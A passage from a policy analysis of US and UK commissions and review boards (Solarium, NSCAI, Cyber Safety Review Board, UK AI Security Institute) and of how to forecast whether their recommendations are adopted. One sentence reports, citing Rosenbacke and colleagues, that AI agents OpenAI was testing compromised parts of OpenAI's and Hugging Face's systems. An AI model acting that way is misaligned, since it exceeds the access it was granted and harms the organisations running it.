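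An advocate's bias can push scores down as well as up. High scores make the commission look successful, but low ones help to argue for more money, and Ma's first priorities for the government include restoring the staff and budgets of cyber agencies. Stricter scoring may therefore explain part of the 2025 fall. Under the published definition, a recommendation is implemented once it is in a law, and the State Department bureau still met that test when Ma downgraded it. Ma's reason is sensible, since the commission didn't intend an office without a leader or enough staff. But earlier counts may have been more lenient towards laws that agencies never properly funded, in which case the 2024 peak was too high.

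The problem is easier to manage because CSC 2.0 explains its view of each recommendation, so an outsider can check the relevant law or budget. The AI commission's successor has a different purpose. Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation with Bajraktari as chief executive and Work on its board. It planned new research on AI and other technologies in areas such as defence and the economy. The Solarium commission is now much easier to assess than the AI commission, which may also have helped its reputation.

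### Whether legislators on the commission made the difference

Staff of the Solarium commission thought having sitting subcommittee chairs as members made the biggest difference. Langevin chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and King sat on the equivalent Senate committee. They could put the commission's proposals on the agenda directly, and the legislators on the commission also signed a letter asking for money to carry out the proposals. This plausibly explains how the provisions became law.

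The AI commission had no legislators as members, yet 19 of its recommendations got into the same act as 22 Solarium provisions, so the Solarium commission didn't necessarily need legislators as members. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one recommendation can need several provisions, and nobody knows how many proposals the AI commission had made by then. Still, the similar numbers make it unlikely that having legislators as members gave the Solarium commission a large advantage. The following year, Langevin did much the same for the AI commission as he had done for the Solarium commission, where he was a member. His subcommittee covered both cyber policy and new technologies, so he had reason to take up the AI commission's proposals without belonging to it.

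The Future of Defense Task Force (2023), a House panel on long-term threats and military technology, was made up entirely of legislators and had a mixed record. A year and a half after publishing its 55 recommendations, it reviewed them itself and found 14 fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 partly implemented or begun, and seven stalled. Its success rate was 25 per cent if only full or nearly full implementation counts, and 87 per cent if any action does. The lower figure is no better than the Solarium commission's early results. Legislators can also bring partisan disputes into a commission, as they did on the 2010 deficit commission.

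The subject probably helped more. FDD describes cybersecurity as an issue on which the parties had no fixed positions, and AI in defence was similar at the time. Members of both parties worried about China, and most proposals gave agencies new tasks without taking much from anyone. Having colleagues on the commission didn't help when a recommendation threatened the jurisdiction of legislators' own committees. The Solarium commission wanted each chamber to create a single committee for cybersecurity, but Ma reports that Congress has shown "no appetite" for this.

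Both commissions could also get their proposals enacted through the annual defence bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. A commission that has draft text ready by spring can have it in law by the end of the year without a separate vote on each idea. Montgomery recalled that the pandemic disrupted lobbying in 2020, so people looking for material for the bill found the Solarium proposals among the easiest to obtain. The same disruption may have helped the AI commission.

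A change to a Pentagon reporting line fits easily into the defence bill, but a national privacy law needs the agreement of committees that don't write the bill. This route therefore favoured the AI commission's narrower military proposals, so the commission's wide framing may have made little difference to how many of its recommendations were adopted.

The defence bill was also the one advantage that a reader could have seen in 2018. The armed services committees founded both commissions in a bill they write every year, so they would have somewhere to put the recommendations when the reports arrived. For a new congressional commission, being created in an annual bill deserves more weight than whether legislators sit on it. The adjustment should still be modest, because Congress has created other commissions through defence acts, and some of them must be among the congressional panels with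 the weaker record in Tama's study.

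## The Cyber Safety Review Board: influential reports and no legal protection

Congress created both technology commissions by statute, so no president could close them alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents for the US government from 2022, had no such protection. Its third report, in April 2024, led Microsoft to accept responsibility for a long list of security failures. Less than a year later, a new administration dismissed every member during another investigation.

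### A board inside a department

President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity directed the secretary of homeland security to set up the board. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the accident investigator to which the financial crisis commission had also compared itself. Unlike the NTSB, which rests on a statute, the cyber board rested on the order and on the secretary's general power to create advisory committees. Such committees expire after two years unless the secretary renews them. The secretary passed the job of appointing standing members to the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

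The other charter features were mostly weak too. The board had no subpoena power, and the department supplied its staff and money. SecurityWeek notes that members were unpaid volunteers without regulatory or enforcement authority. The membership was the exception. Of the 12 people who took part in the Microsoft review, eight were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and the other four worked for a bank, the telecoms company Verizon and two non-profit organisations.

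Some specialists doubted from the start that the NTSB model would work. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reports that Jim Langevin, the congressman who served on the Solarium commission, questioned whether it suited a field without regulation. In aviation, a regulator can turn an investigator's recommendations into rules, but most software companies had no such regulator. Another sceptic thought such investigations take so long that a cyber version would be almost impossible. The board largely answered that objection by publishing three reports in its first 26 months.

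### The first two reviews

The 2021 order directed the board to begin by reviewing the Russian hack of customers of the software company SolarWinds, but the board never did. Its first review covered a serious flaw that researchers had found in late 2021 in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of programs. In its July 2022 report, the board warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for years. The order had already promoted some of the board's recommendations, such as keeping better inventories of software components, so later progress on them is poor evidence of the board's influence.

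The second report, in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods, such as hijacking a victim's phone number to receive the login codes sent to it. The board wanted telecoms regulators to act against this, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that November. But the FCC had proposed them in 2021, before the board had any members, so the report can't have prompted the rules, though it may have helped get them adopted.

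### The intrusion into Microsoft's email service

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their targets included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

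When a person logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves the user may enter, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge tokens and enter accounts without a password. Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type, after a manual replacement contributed to a large outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts as well.

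The State Department detected the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security team had written a custom alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

The board interviewed 20 organisations and compared Microsoft's practices with those of Google, Amazon and Oracle. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". The comparison made these conclusions hard to dispute, because at least one major provider already used each technical protection the board recommended for login systems.

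Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key and could not confirm any of them. In September 2023 it published a blog post saying the key had probably come from a file that one of its systems saved during a crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence the key was ever in such a file, and it told the board so in November, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024.

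The Department of Homeland Security published the report on 2 April 2024, less than eight months after the secretary announced the review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024). British inquiries have taken just over three years on average.

### How much of the change the board can claim

Microsoft's response is a better measure of this report's influence than the adoption rate of its recommendations. Sixteen of the 25 recommendations were at least partly for Microsoft or for cloud providers in general, and only seven were mainly for federal agencies. One of those seven encouraged the government's standards institute to continue releasing updates, so it would count as a success if the institute just kept doing what it was already doing.

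Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered the report before the House Committee on Homeland Security in June 2024. The board's work led to the hearing, which the committee's *ICYMI* (2024) describes as an examination of the company's security culture in the wake of the report. TechTarget reports that Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised and said Microsoft was addressing all the board's recommendations. According to Semafor (2024), he also said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had taken personal responsibility for security, which would matter more than even the company's work on AI. Microsoft would make security part of performance reviews across the company.

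The dates make it hard to tell how much credit the board deserves for Microsoft's changes. Microsoft launched its main security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the board's report came out. It had also stopped charging extra for detailed logs by the time the board recommended that all providers do so. But the programme may have been partly an early response to the board, since it began almost three months after the government announced the review and in the same month that Microsoft started giving evidence.

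Microsoft also had other reasons to improve its security. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into some of its own sensitive email accounts, which would have embarrassed the company even without the board. Smith (2024), in *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, told the committee that the security work was "in part" a response to the board's report. That seems about right, though he was unlikely to give the report less credit before a committee that admired it.

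The board can most credibly claim credit for a much smaller change, the corrected blog post. Microsoft had known about the error for months and had told the board that it was "not material". After the board repeatedly asked in writing when a correction would appear, Microsoft promised on 5 March 2024 to publish one in the near future, and did so a week later. The board's influence on the commitments about Nadella's role and performance reviews is less certain. It probably deserves a good share of the credit, because they came after the report and match its first recommendation, that the chief executive focus directly on security and hold other leaders accountable. But these were promises about how Microsoft would run itself, and they don't show that its products became harder to break into.

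### Conflicts of interest and missing powers

A board made up of officials and company executives will eventually investigate a member's employer, customer or competitor. The board handled commercial conflicts of interest fairly well in the Microsoft review. Heather Adkins of Google, its usual deputy chair, took no part, and none of the 12 participants worked for a rival cloud provider. The next investigation, into the Chinese hacking of American telecoms companies, would have been harder because Verizon was among the reported victims and one of its executives had sat on the Microsoft review.

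The government members had conflicts too, and could less easily recuse themselves. CISA and the White House budget office each had an official on the board, and both were among the bodies the board asked to act. This may explain why the board wrote much more sharply about Microsoft than about the federal programme that had approved Microsoft's services for government use. Having officials on the board could also have helped get its recommendations adopted, as the Solarium commission found when it brought officials into its drafting.

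Details of the Microsoft review weaken the case for subpoena power. Microsoft fully cooperated, and the board believed the company had answered all its questions as well as it could. The biggest gap in the report was how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had not kept the logs needed to determine this, so a subpoena could not have produced them. When Microsoft declined to explain its thinking about the blog post, it cited the confidentiality of legal advice, which normally defeats a subpoena too.

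Still, Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government and could not risk looking obstructive. A foreign company, or one facing lawsuits from its customers, might have refused to cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security evidently saw this risk. In 2023 it asked Congress to put the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

A different criticism, published in Lawfare, was that the order gave little guidance on which incidents deserved a review and left the board's support staff without steady work between reviews. This may have mattered more for the board's results. NTSB staff use such periods to track whether anyone has carried out earlier recommendations. The cyber board's staff could likewise have checked Microsoft's promises for as long as the board existed.

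### The dismissal and the attempts to replace it

On 21 January 2025, Donald Trump's first full day back in office, the administration removed all the board's members. The acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, had signed a memo ending memberships of several advisory committees. The memo's stated reason, quoted by SecurityWeek, was "eliminating the misuse of resources", although the board's members were unpaid. The board never finished its investigation of Salt Typhoon, the group behind the telecoms hacking.

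There is little sign that the Microsoft report provoked the dismissals. Huffman's memo also covered committees that had criticised nobody so prominently, which a grievance against one board would not explain. The board's good reputation apparently didn't protect it. As acting secretary, Huffman couldn't revoke the president's order establishing the board, but he could stop its investigations by removing its members.

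The department's AI Safety and Security Board had the same weakness. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for it. FedScoop reported its launch as a body focused on AI and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. In November 2024 it helped produce a voluntary framework for dividing responsibility for AI safety among developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Huffman's memo probably ended the board. Its members were far more famous than the cyber board's, but this made no apparent difference.

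The cyber board still had no replacement on 20 November 2026, when Rosenzweig (2026) complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that nobody independent could examine a series of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and two federal agencies. Two bills would fill the gap. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the Democratic senator Ed Markey for a board with subpoena power and technical staff. Its five members would need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It would investigate attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. The second bill, which has support from both parties, would create a joint cyber and AI review board, as *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports. Both bills will lapse if Congress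 doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Forecasting survival separately from influence

In April 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been optimistic about the board's influence, which depended on its expertise and on how much Microsoft cared about its own standing with the government. The forecaster could also have doubted that the board would last, because its survival depended mostly on an election seven months away.

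Suppose that in mid-2024 a forecaster had to estimate the chance that the board would publish another report by the end of 2025. The board had published about one a year, so 80 per cent would be a fair estimate if it survived. Suppose also that the White House had a 50 per cent chance of changing party, and that a new administration would close the board 60 per cent of the time and the existing one 5 per cent of the time. The chance of survival is then 67.5 per cent, and the chance of a report falls to 54 per cent. No report came, so this forecast would have a Brier score of 0.29, against 0.64 for a forecast of 80 per cent that ignored the risk of closure. The 60 per cent chance of closure under a new administration is easy to choose in hindsight, but even 30 per cent would have lowered the forecast to 66 per cent.

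The record of British inquiries shows that a weak legal basis alone doesn't predict an early end. But the cyber board's admirers were security professionals, who had much less political influence than bereaved families. The board also had no closing date, so it would eventually face a president who hadn't created it, whereas a commission that reports within 18 months may finish before a new president takes office.

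A statute doesn't guarantee a working body either, as the State Department's cyber bureau showed. In the same month that the cyber board lost its members, Trump removed the three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had created by law, and left it without a quorum. CISA is also a statutory agency, and Rosenzweig notes that it had gone without a leader since January 2025. Markey's board would need a president willing to nominate its members. Forecasters predicting whether a body will survive should therefore check whether it has enough members to act and has published anything in the past year.

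## From charter to probability: what the finished cases show and how to forecast a new one

In the finished cases, strong charters and good results did not go together. The 9/11 Commission and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had similar powers, and each reported 20 months after the law that created it, but only the 9/11 Commission led to changes in the law. A board with no statute, subpoena power or budget of its own got Microsoft to accept a long list of failings.

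| | 9/11 Commission | Financial crisis commission | NSCAI | Solarium commission | Cyber Safety Review Board | British public inquiries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Statute | Statute | Statute | Statute | Executive order | Minister's decision, often under the 2005 Act |
| Time to report | 20 months | 20 months | About 2½ years | About 1½ years | Under 8 months (Microsoft) | Just over 3 years on average |
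| Budget and staff | $15 million in the end | $9.8 million in the end | About $5 million a year, staff of 26 | Own staff and executive director | None of its own | £69.4 million on average, 2015–2024 |
| Information rights | Subpoena | Subpoena | Agencies cooperated | Agencies held four seats | Voluntary cooperation | Usually compulsory |
| Membership | Five from each party | Six Democratic and four Republican appointees | 15, no sitting legislators | 14, including four legislators | Officials and outside specialists | Minister chooses the chair |
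| Reporting duty | Findings and recommendations | Findings only | Interim and final reports | A strategy, then annual progress reviews | A report on each review | A report, with no duty to reply |
| Result | 32 of 41 recommendations finished by 2011 | No recommendations, three rival accounts | 19 recommendations in one defence act, more in the next | 58% fully or partly implemented after two years | Microsoft accepted the criticism; a new administration removed all members | About 22% of recommendations adopted |

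There is good evidence that a commission's legal basis affects whether it survives, but only weak evidence that it affects whether its recommendations are adopted. An acting secretary removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board with a memo, while all four commissions created by statute finished their work. But Tama found that commissions created by the executive have more impact. An executive order is therefore a fairly good sign for a panel that will report within a year, but a bad sign for a board that has to outlast the president who signed the order.

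There is good evidence that reporting duties matter in one extreme case. Congress did not ask the financial crisis commission for recommendations, so there were none to adopt, however good its other features were. There is no evidence that a duty to reply to recommendations makes their adoption more likely. There is good evidence that compulsory powers to obtain information affect what a commission can find out, but none that they affect what the government does afterwards.

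The evidence on timeline is weak, and it is more about when a commission reports than how many months it has. The financial crisis commission reported after the main law had passed. The evidence on membership is also weak but fairly consistent. The two American commissions split evenly between the parties, on 9/11 and wartime contracting, were unanimous, while the one with a six-to-four majority was not. In Australia, members of a royal commission on aged care disagreed about some of its 148 recommendations. According to The Conversation's *We studied 50 years of royal commissions*, this gave governments more freedom to adopt only what suited them.

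The evidence on budget is weak and gives no reason to expect more from a well-funded commission. There is no evidence on staff numbers because none of the adoption studies tested them. The best-supported predictor is whether the commission followed a crisis, which is not a feature of the charter.

### Why the cases can't settle more

With five American bodies and seven things to compare (the six features and the legal basis), some set of weights would almost certainly fit the results perfectly, whatever the results had been. The British inquiries add little evidence because so many of them share one Act. Several features also occur together. A congressional commission usually has a statute, members chosen by party leaders and a slow start, so five cases can't show which of these affected the outcome.

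Founders' motives cause a further problem, because they affect which commissions exist. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* examines when Chilean governments appointed commissions after critical events between 1990 and 2022. It argues that commissions help governments avoid blame, but governments avoid appointing them when handing authority to experts looks too risky. If this is true elsewhere, the commissions that would have been most dangerous to their founders are missing from the table because nobody appointed them.

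Studies that begin with successful commissions have a different weakness. In *Royal Commissions and Policy Influence*, Mintrom, O'Neill and O'Connor (2020) looked for what three influential Australian royal commissions had in common. They picked these three for their success from about 130 commissions over 50 years, as Mintrom explains in *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*. They found three strategies: describing the problem in a way that wins broad support, mobilising groups that already care about it, and planning ahead for implementation.

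The commission on the 2009 bushfires in Victoria, for example, streamed its hearings and kept the affected communities involved. The state government accepted all but one of its recommendations and committed more than $900 million to them. The commission on child sexual abuse held follow-up hearings to check what organisations had done since they first gave evidence. These practices are sensible, but the study has no unsuccessful commissions for comparison. If three quarters of all royal commissions used a strategy that had no effect, three successful ones picked at random would still all have used it 42 per cent of the time (0.75³).

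The outcome of the third case, on Aboriginal land rights, may owe as much to the charter as to strategy. Gough Whitlam's government had already decided to recognise those rights when it asked the judge Edward Woodward in 1973 how to do so. Woodward presented the recommendations as a way to honour that commitment. But a rival government introduced the 1976 bill, which contained key elements of the report, so the founder's intentions can't be the whole explanation either.

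Australian commissions in general probably do less well than these three. Knowt's *Royal Commissions in Australia*, student notes on an unnamed study, gives an implementation rate of 45 per cent for 444 recommendations. The figure is worth following up but too poorly documented to use as a base rate.

The same bias can affect much larger samples. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) codes fifty older control mechanisms, such as the football referee and the second signature on a payment, and finds that almost all of them began as a single rule. If all fifty lasted, the sample leaves out the single rules that failed and disappeared, so it can't show that starting small improves a mechanism's odds of lasting.

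### The procedure in seven steps

These limits rule out a precise formula, but a forecaster can still work in a fixed order:

1. Define the outcome, with a date and a resolution criterion.
2. Choose the comparison class, meaning the past bodies most like the new one.
3. Take the base rate for that outcome in that class.
4. Adjust it for the features of the charter.
5. Multiply by the chance that the body comes into existence and reports.
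6. Record the forecast and the reasons for it before anyone knows the answer.
7. Score it once the date has passed.

The first step, defining success, prevents a later argument about whether the forecast came true. In December 2010 Blahous wrote for the Hoover Institution that the president's deficit commission had "surpassed all reasonable expectations", because a majority of its members had backed bold proposals. Congress never enacted them. A forecast that the commission would "succeed" would have been right if success meant majority support among its members, but wrong if it meant legislation.

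The second step depends on a body's powers, not its name. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a permanent agency that could make rules, fine companies and issue emergency orders. Tama's adoption rates don't apply to such an agency because it would not have to persuade anyone to adopt its recommendations. The right comparison is with other regulators, and the useful questions are whether the agency issues rules and whether courts uphold them.

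### Equal weights and where they fail

A simple tally is a reasonable way to make the adjustment in step four. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts at least as well as expert judgement. In one of his examples, an equally weighted sum predicted students' grades better than human judges did.

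Experts often know which factors matter and in which direction, but they are much worse at combining them, because they weigh the same fact differently from one case to the next. A tally weighs each fact the same way every time. Statistical weights would also be consistent, but weights estimated from a handful of cases mostly reflect luck.

Getting the weights wrong also reduces accuracy less than one might expect. Suppose three unrelated factors, measured on the same scale, should have weights of 3, 2 and 1. An equal-weight total has a correlation of 0.93 with the correct total (6 / (√14 × √3)), so the two will rank most cases similarly. If the factors tend to occur together, the correlation is even higher.

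Equal weights fail when one factor can decide the outcome alone. In a tally, the financial crisis commission would have earned points for its subpoenas and its budget, although it had no recommendations for anyone to adopt. A forecaster should check for such deciding factors first and leave them out of the tally. Equal weights also fail when a factor counted as a plus is associated with worse outcomes. Hanretty and Koop's results suggest that legislators write stronger protections where politicians are less trustworthy, so counting each protection as a plus could make forecasts across countries less accurate.

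A tally of features ranks commissions, and turning that ranking into a probability requires a base rate. A simple rule is to start from the base rate, add or subtract five percentage points for each feature when some evidence indicates whether it helps or hurts, and ignore the other features. Five points is a judgement, chosen to be small enough that three or four mistakes in the same direction won't make the forecast useless.

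### Baird's proposal for a congressional AI commission

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, calls on Congress to create a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to make an initial report. Zoë Baird is a former adviser to the US commerce secretary and used to run the Markle Foundation. The members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, public interest representatives and independent experts. They would answer four questions:

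- What should the federal government do about AI, and what capabilities does it need?
- What are the duties of the companies that build and use AI, and how should government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

A suitable outcome to forecast is whether the US government fully or partly adopts the first key recommendation in the commission's initial report within two years of publication. Specifying the first recommendation in advance prevents the forecaster from choosing an easier one later. The comparison class is the 55 national security commissions in Tama's dataset. The data are old, ending in January 2009, but the Solarium commission's result in 2022 does not suggest that the adoption rate has collapsed.

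It is unclear whether to treat the commission as a crisis commission or an agenda commission. Heads of AI companies have warned publicly about the pace of development, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. Both support treating it as a crisis commission, but no disaster has produced a group comparable to the 9/11 families. If the commission is equally likely to behave as either type, the starting rate is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.595.

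The adjustments are all judgements:

| Feature | Baird's proposal | Adjustment, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Congress creates it | −5 |
| Mandate | Four very broad questions | −5 |
| Timeline | Report arrives as a new Congress considers AI laws | +5 |
| Membership | Bipartisan, with developers included | 0 |
| Reporting duties | Initial report, no duty to reply | 0 |
| Budget, staff and information rights | Not specified | 0 |

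The total is −5, which brings the forecast to 54.5 per cent. Membership gets no points because a balance between the parties is normal for a congressional commission. The seats for developers could help or hurt the commission. Two members of NSCAI, from Google and Microsoft, abstained from two chapters of its report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Developers on Baird's commission would have similar conflicts over much of its report. But companies are less likely to fight proposals they helped write.

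President Trump's likely resistance deserves no separate deduction, because the five points off for legal basis already cover it.

### The chance that it exists and reports

The 54.5 per cent applies only if Congress creates the commission, which is unlikely. An earlier bill from representatives Ken Buck, Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo called for a panel of 20 AI experts (Fox News, *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission*). In November 2025, Itemlive (2025) still described it as a proposal.

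Legislators have also moved towards a different kind of body, a committee of their own members. Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI in September 2026 (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for majority leader suggesting a select committee, and did not mention a commission (Hickenlooper 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress, the think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, has also argued for a joint committee (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

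A committee is easier to create than a statutory commission because the Senate can set up its own without the House or the president. A statutory commission needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress faced a similar choice after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Tama argued in *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* that an independent bipartisan investigation might help bring about reform. The House passed a bill to create a commission, the Senate blocked it, and the House then formed a select committee. Congress didn't create a commission even after a violent attack on itself, so it is unlikely to create one on a technology.

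A reasonable estimate is a 15 per cent chance that Congress creates the commission by the end of 2027. If it does, the chance of an initial report might be 80 per cent within a year of the law, but perhaps only 20 per cent within the six months that Baird wants, since Straus estimates that appointing members and hiring staff can take that long. Baird's precedent is a task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, which produced a detailed plan for sharing intelligence in its first six months. But that task force was private, so it needed no law and no appointments by party leaders.

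Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.545 = 0.065, or about 6.5 per cent. The choice between crisis and agenda changes the result as follows:

| Chance that it behaves as a crisis commission | Starting rate | After the adjustments | After allowing for creation and report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 48.0% | 43.0% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 48.8% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 54.5% | 6.5% |
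| 75% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 7.9% |

Once the commission exists, the classification matters much more than the charter, because it can move the forecast by 23 points while the charter adjustments here move it by five. Before then, the chance that the commission is created matters most. Doubling that chance to 30 per cent would raise the final figure to 13 per cent, a larger increase than any change in the classification could produce.

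The forecaster should record the three probabilities separately as well as their product. If Congress never creates the commission, the 6.5 per cent forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.004, but that score won't show whether 54.5 per cent was a good estimate. In that case, the forecasts about reporting and adoption should be void, and only the 15 per cent forecast of the commission's creation should be scored.

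### Why ten recommendations are not ten separate tests

Suppose the commission does report and makes ten key recommendations, each with a 54.5 per cent chance of adoption. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.455¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,600. The real chance is much higher, because a president who dislikes the report may reject all of it, and a single deadlocked bill could contain most of the proposals.

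A slightly more realistic model has two possible governments. One is hostile, has a 40 per cent chance of being in power, and adopts each recommendation 5 per cent of the time. The other is receptive, has a 60 per cent chance, and adopts each 87.5 per cent of the time. The average is still 54.5 per cent, but the chance that all ten fail is now 24 per cent. The numbers are invented, but any model in which the same government decides on all the recommendations will also raise the chance that they all fail.

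Under the two-government model, ten forecasts about one report contain about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasts. A forecaster who gets nine of them right may simply have guessed correctly how the president would react. Forecasting one recommendation from each of ten commissions tests the method much better than forecasting ten from one.

### The House Democrats' commission

House Democrats already have an AI commission, but it belongs in a different comparison class. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced it in December 2025 and said it would work throughout 2026 (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025)). Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee are its co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee, are ex officio co-chairs. Route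 Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reports that the party encouraged all House Democrats to take part.

Tama's definition excludes this commission, because one party's leader created it and no private citizen is among its leaders. It also lacks the bipartisan membership that Tama thinks makes commissions influential. Its predecessor, a bipartisan task force that Lieu led with the Republican Jay Obernolte, published 89 recommendations in December 2024 (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). A year later, Jeffries said Republicans had "abandoned" it (MLex, *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'*, 2025).

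The new commission gathers evidence by consultation. In May 2026 its co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area meeting researchers, students and labour experts (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026)). Critics worry about the influence of donors. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, found that the commission's five leaders had received unusually large financial support from political groups, executives and investors with links to AI. This doesn't show that the money changed their views, since donors also support politicians who already agree with them.

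In June the co-chairs refused to support a draft AI bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, saying it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). A bipartisan commission would have found it harder to take that position. But this commission's purpose, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), was to look for policies Democrats could take up if they won the House.

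The Democrats won the House, which makes the commission's prospects there much better than its charter suggests. Jeffries will probably become Speaker in January 2027 and control which bills reach the floor, and Lofgren and Pallone are in line to chair their committees. The Senate is harder because, going by Hickenlooper's letter, the Democrats will have no more than 56 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Bills that pass both chambers would then go to a Republican president, who could veto them.

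The definition of the outcome therefore matters more here than for Baird's commission. If the House Democrats' commission publishes specific recommendations by March 2027, a reasonable estimate is a 75 per cent chance that the House passes at least one of them by the end of that year, and a 20 per cent chance that at least one becomes law by then.

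## The UK AI Security Institute: large resources without statutory powers

The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. It has the money and staff that the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. Like the board, it has no statutory basis and cannot make companies cooperate, so it is a good test of whether money and staff can make up for missing legal powers. They seemed to for almost three years, until September 2026, when the White House asked two American companies to hold back their new models and the institute's early access stopped.

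### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gives two main reasons for the state to test AI models. Developers test their own models, but to no common standard, and tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments have. Companies may have cooperated because the institute could run national security tests that they couldn't run themselves.

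The document created a team of civil servants, not a separate legal body. The AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers can therefore change its task, merge it or close it without a vote in Parliament. They gave it its present name in February 2025 and explained the change in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which stressed national security and crime.

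No statute requires the institute to report by a set date either, though it publishes a good deal by choice. According to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, for example, the institute reported in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider its technical staff its most critical asset and say it has attracted top specialists despite paying less than private companies. The institute also has good connections in government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the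 Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Access by consent

Leading AI companies let the institute test their models before release, but they do so voluntarily and can stop without breaking any law. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

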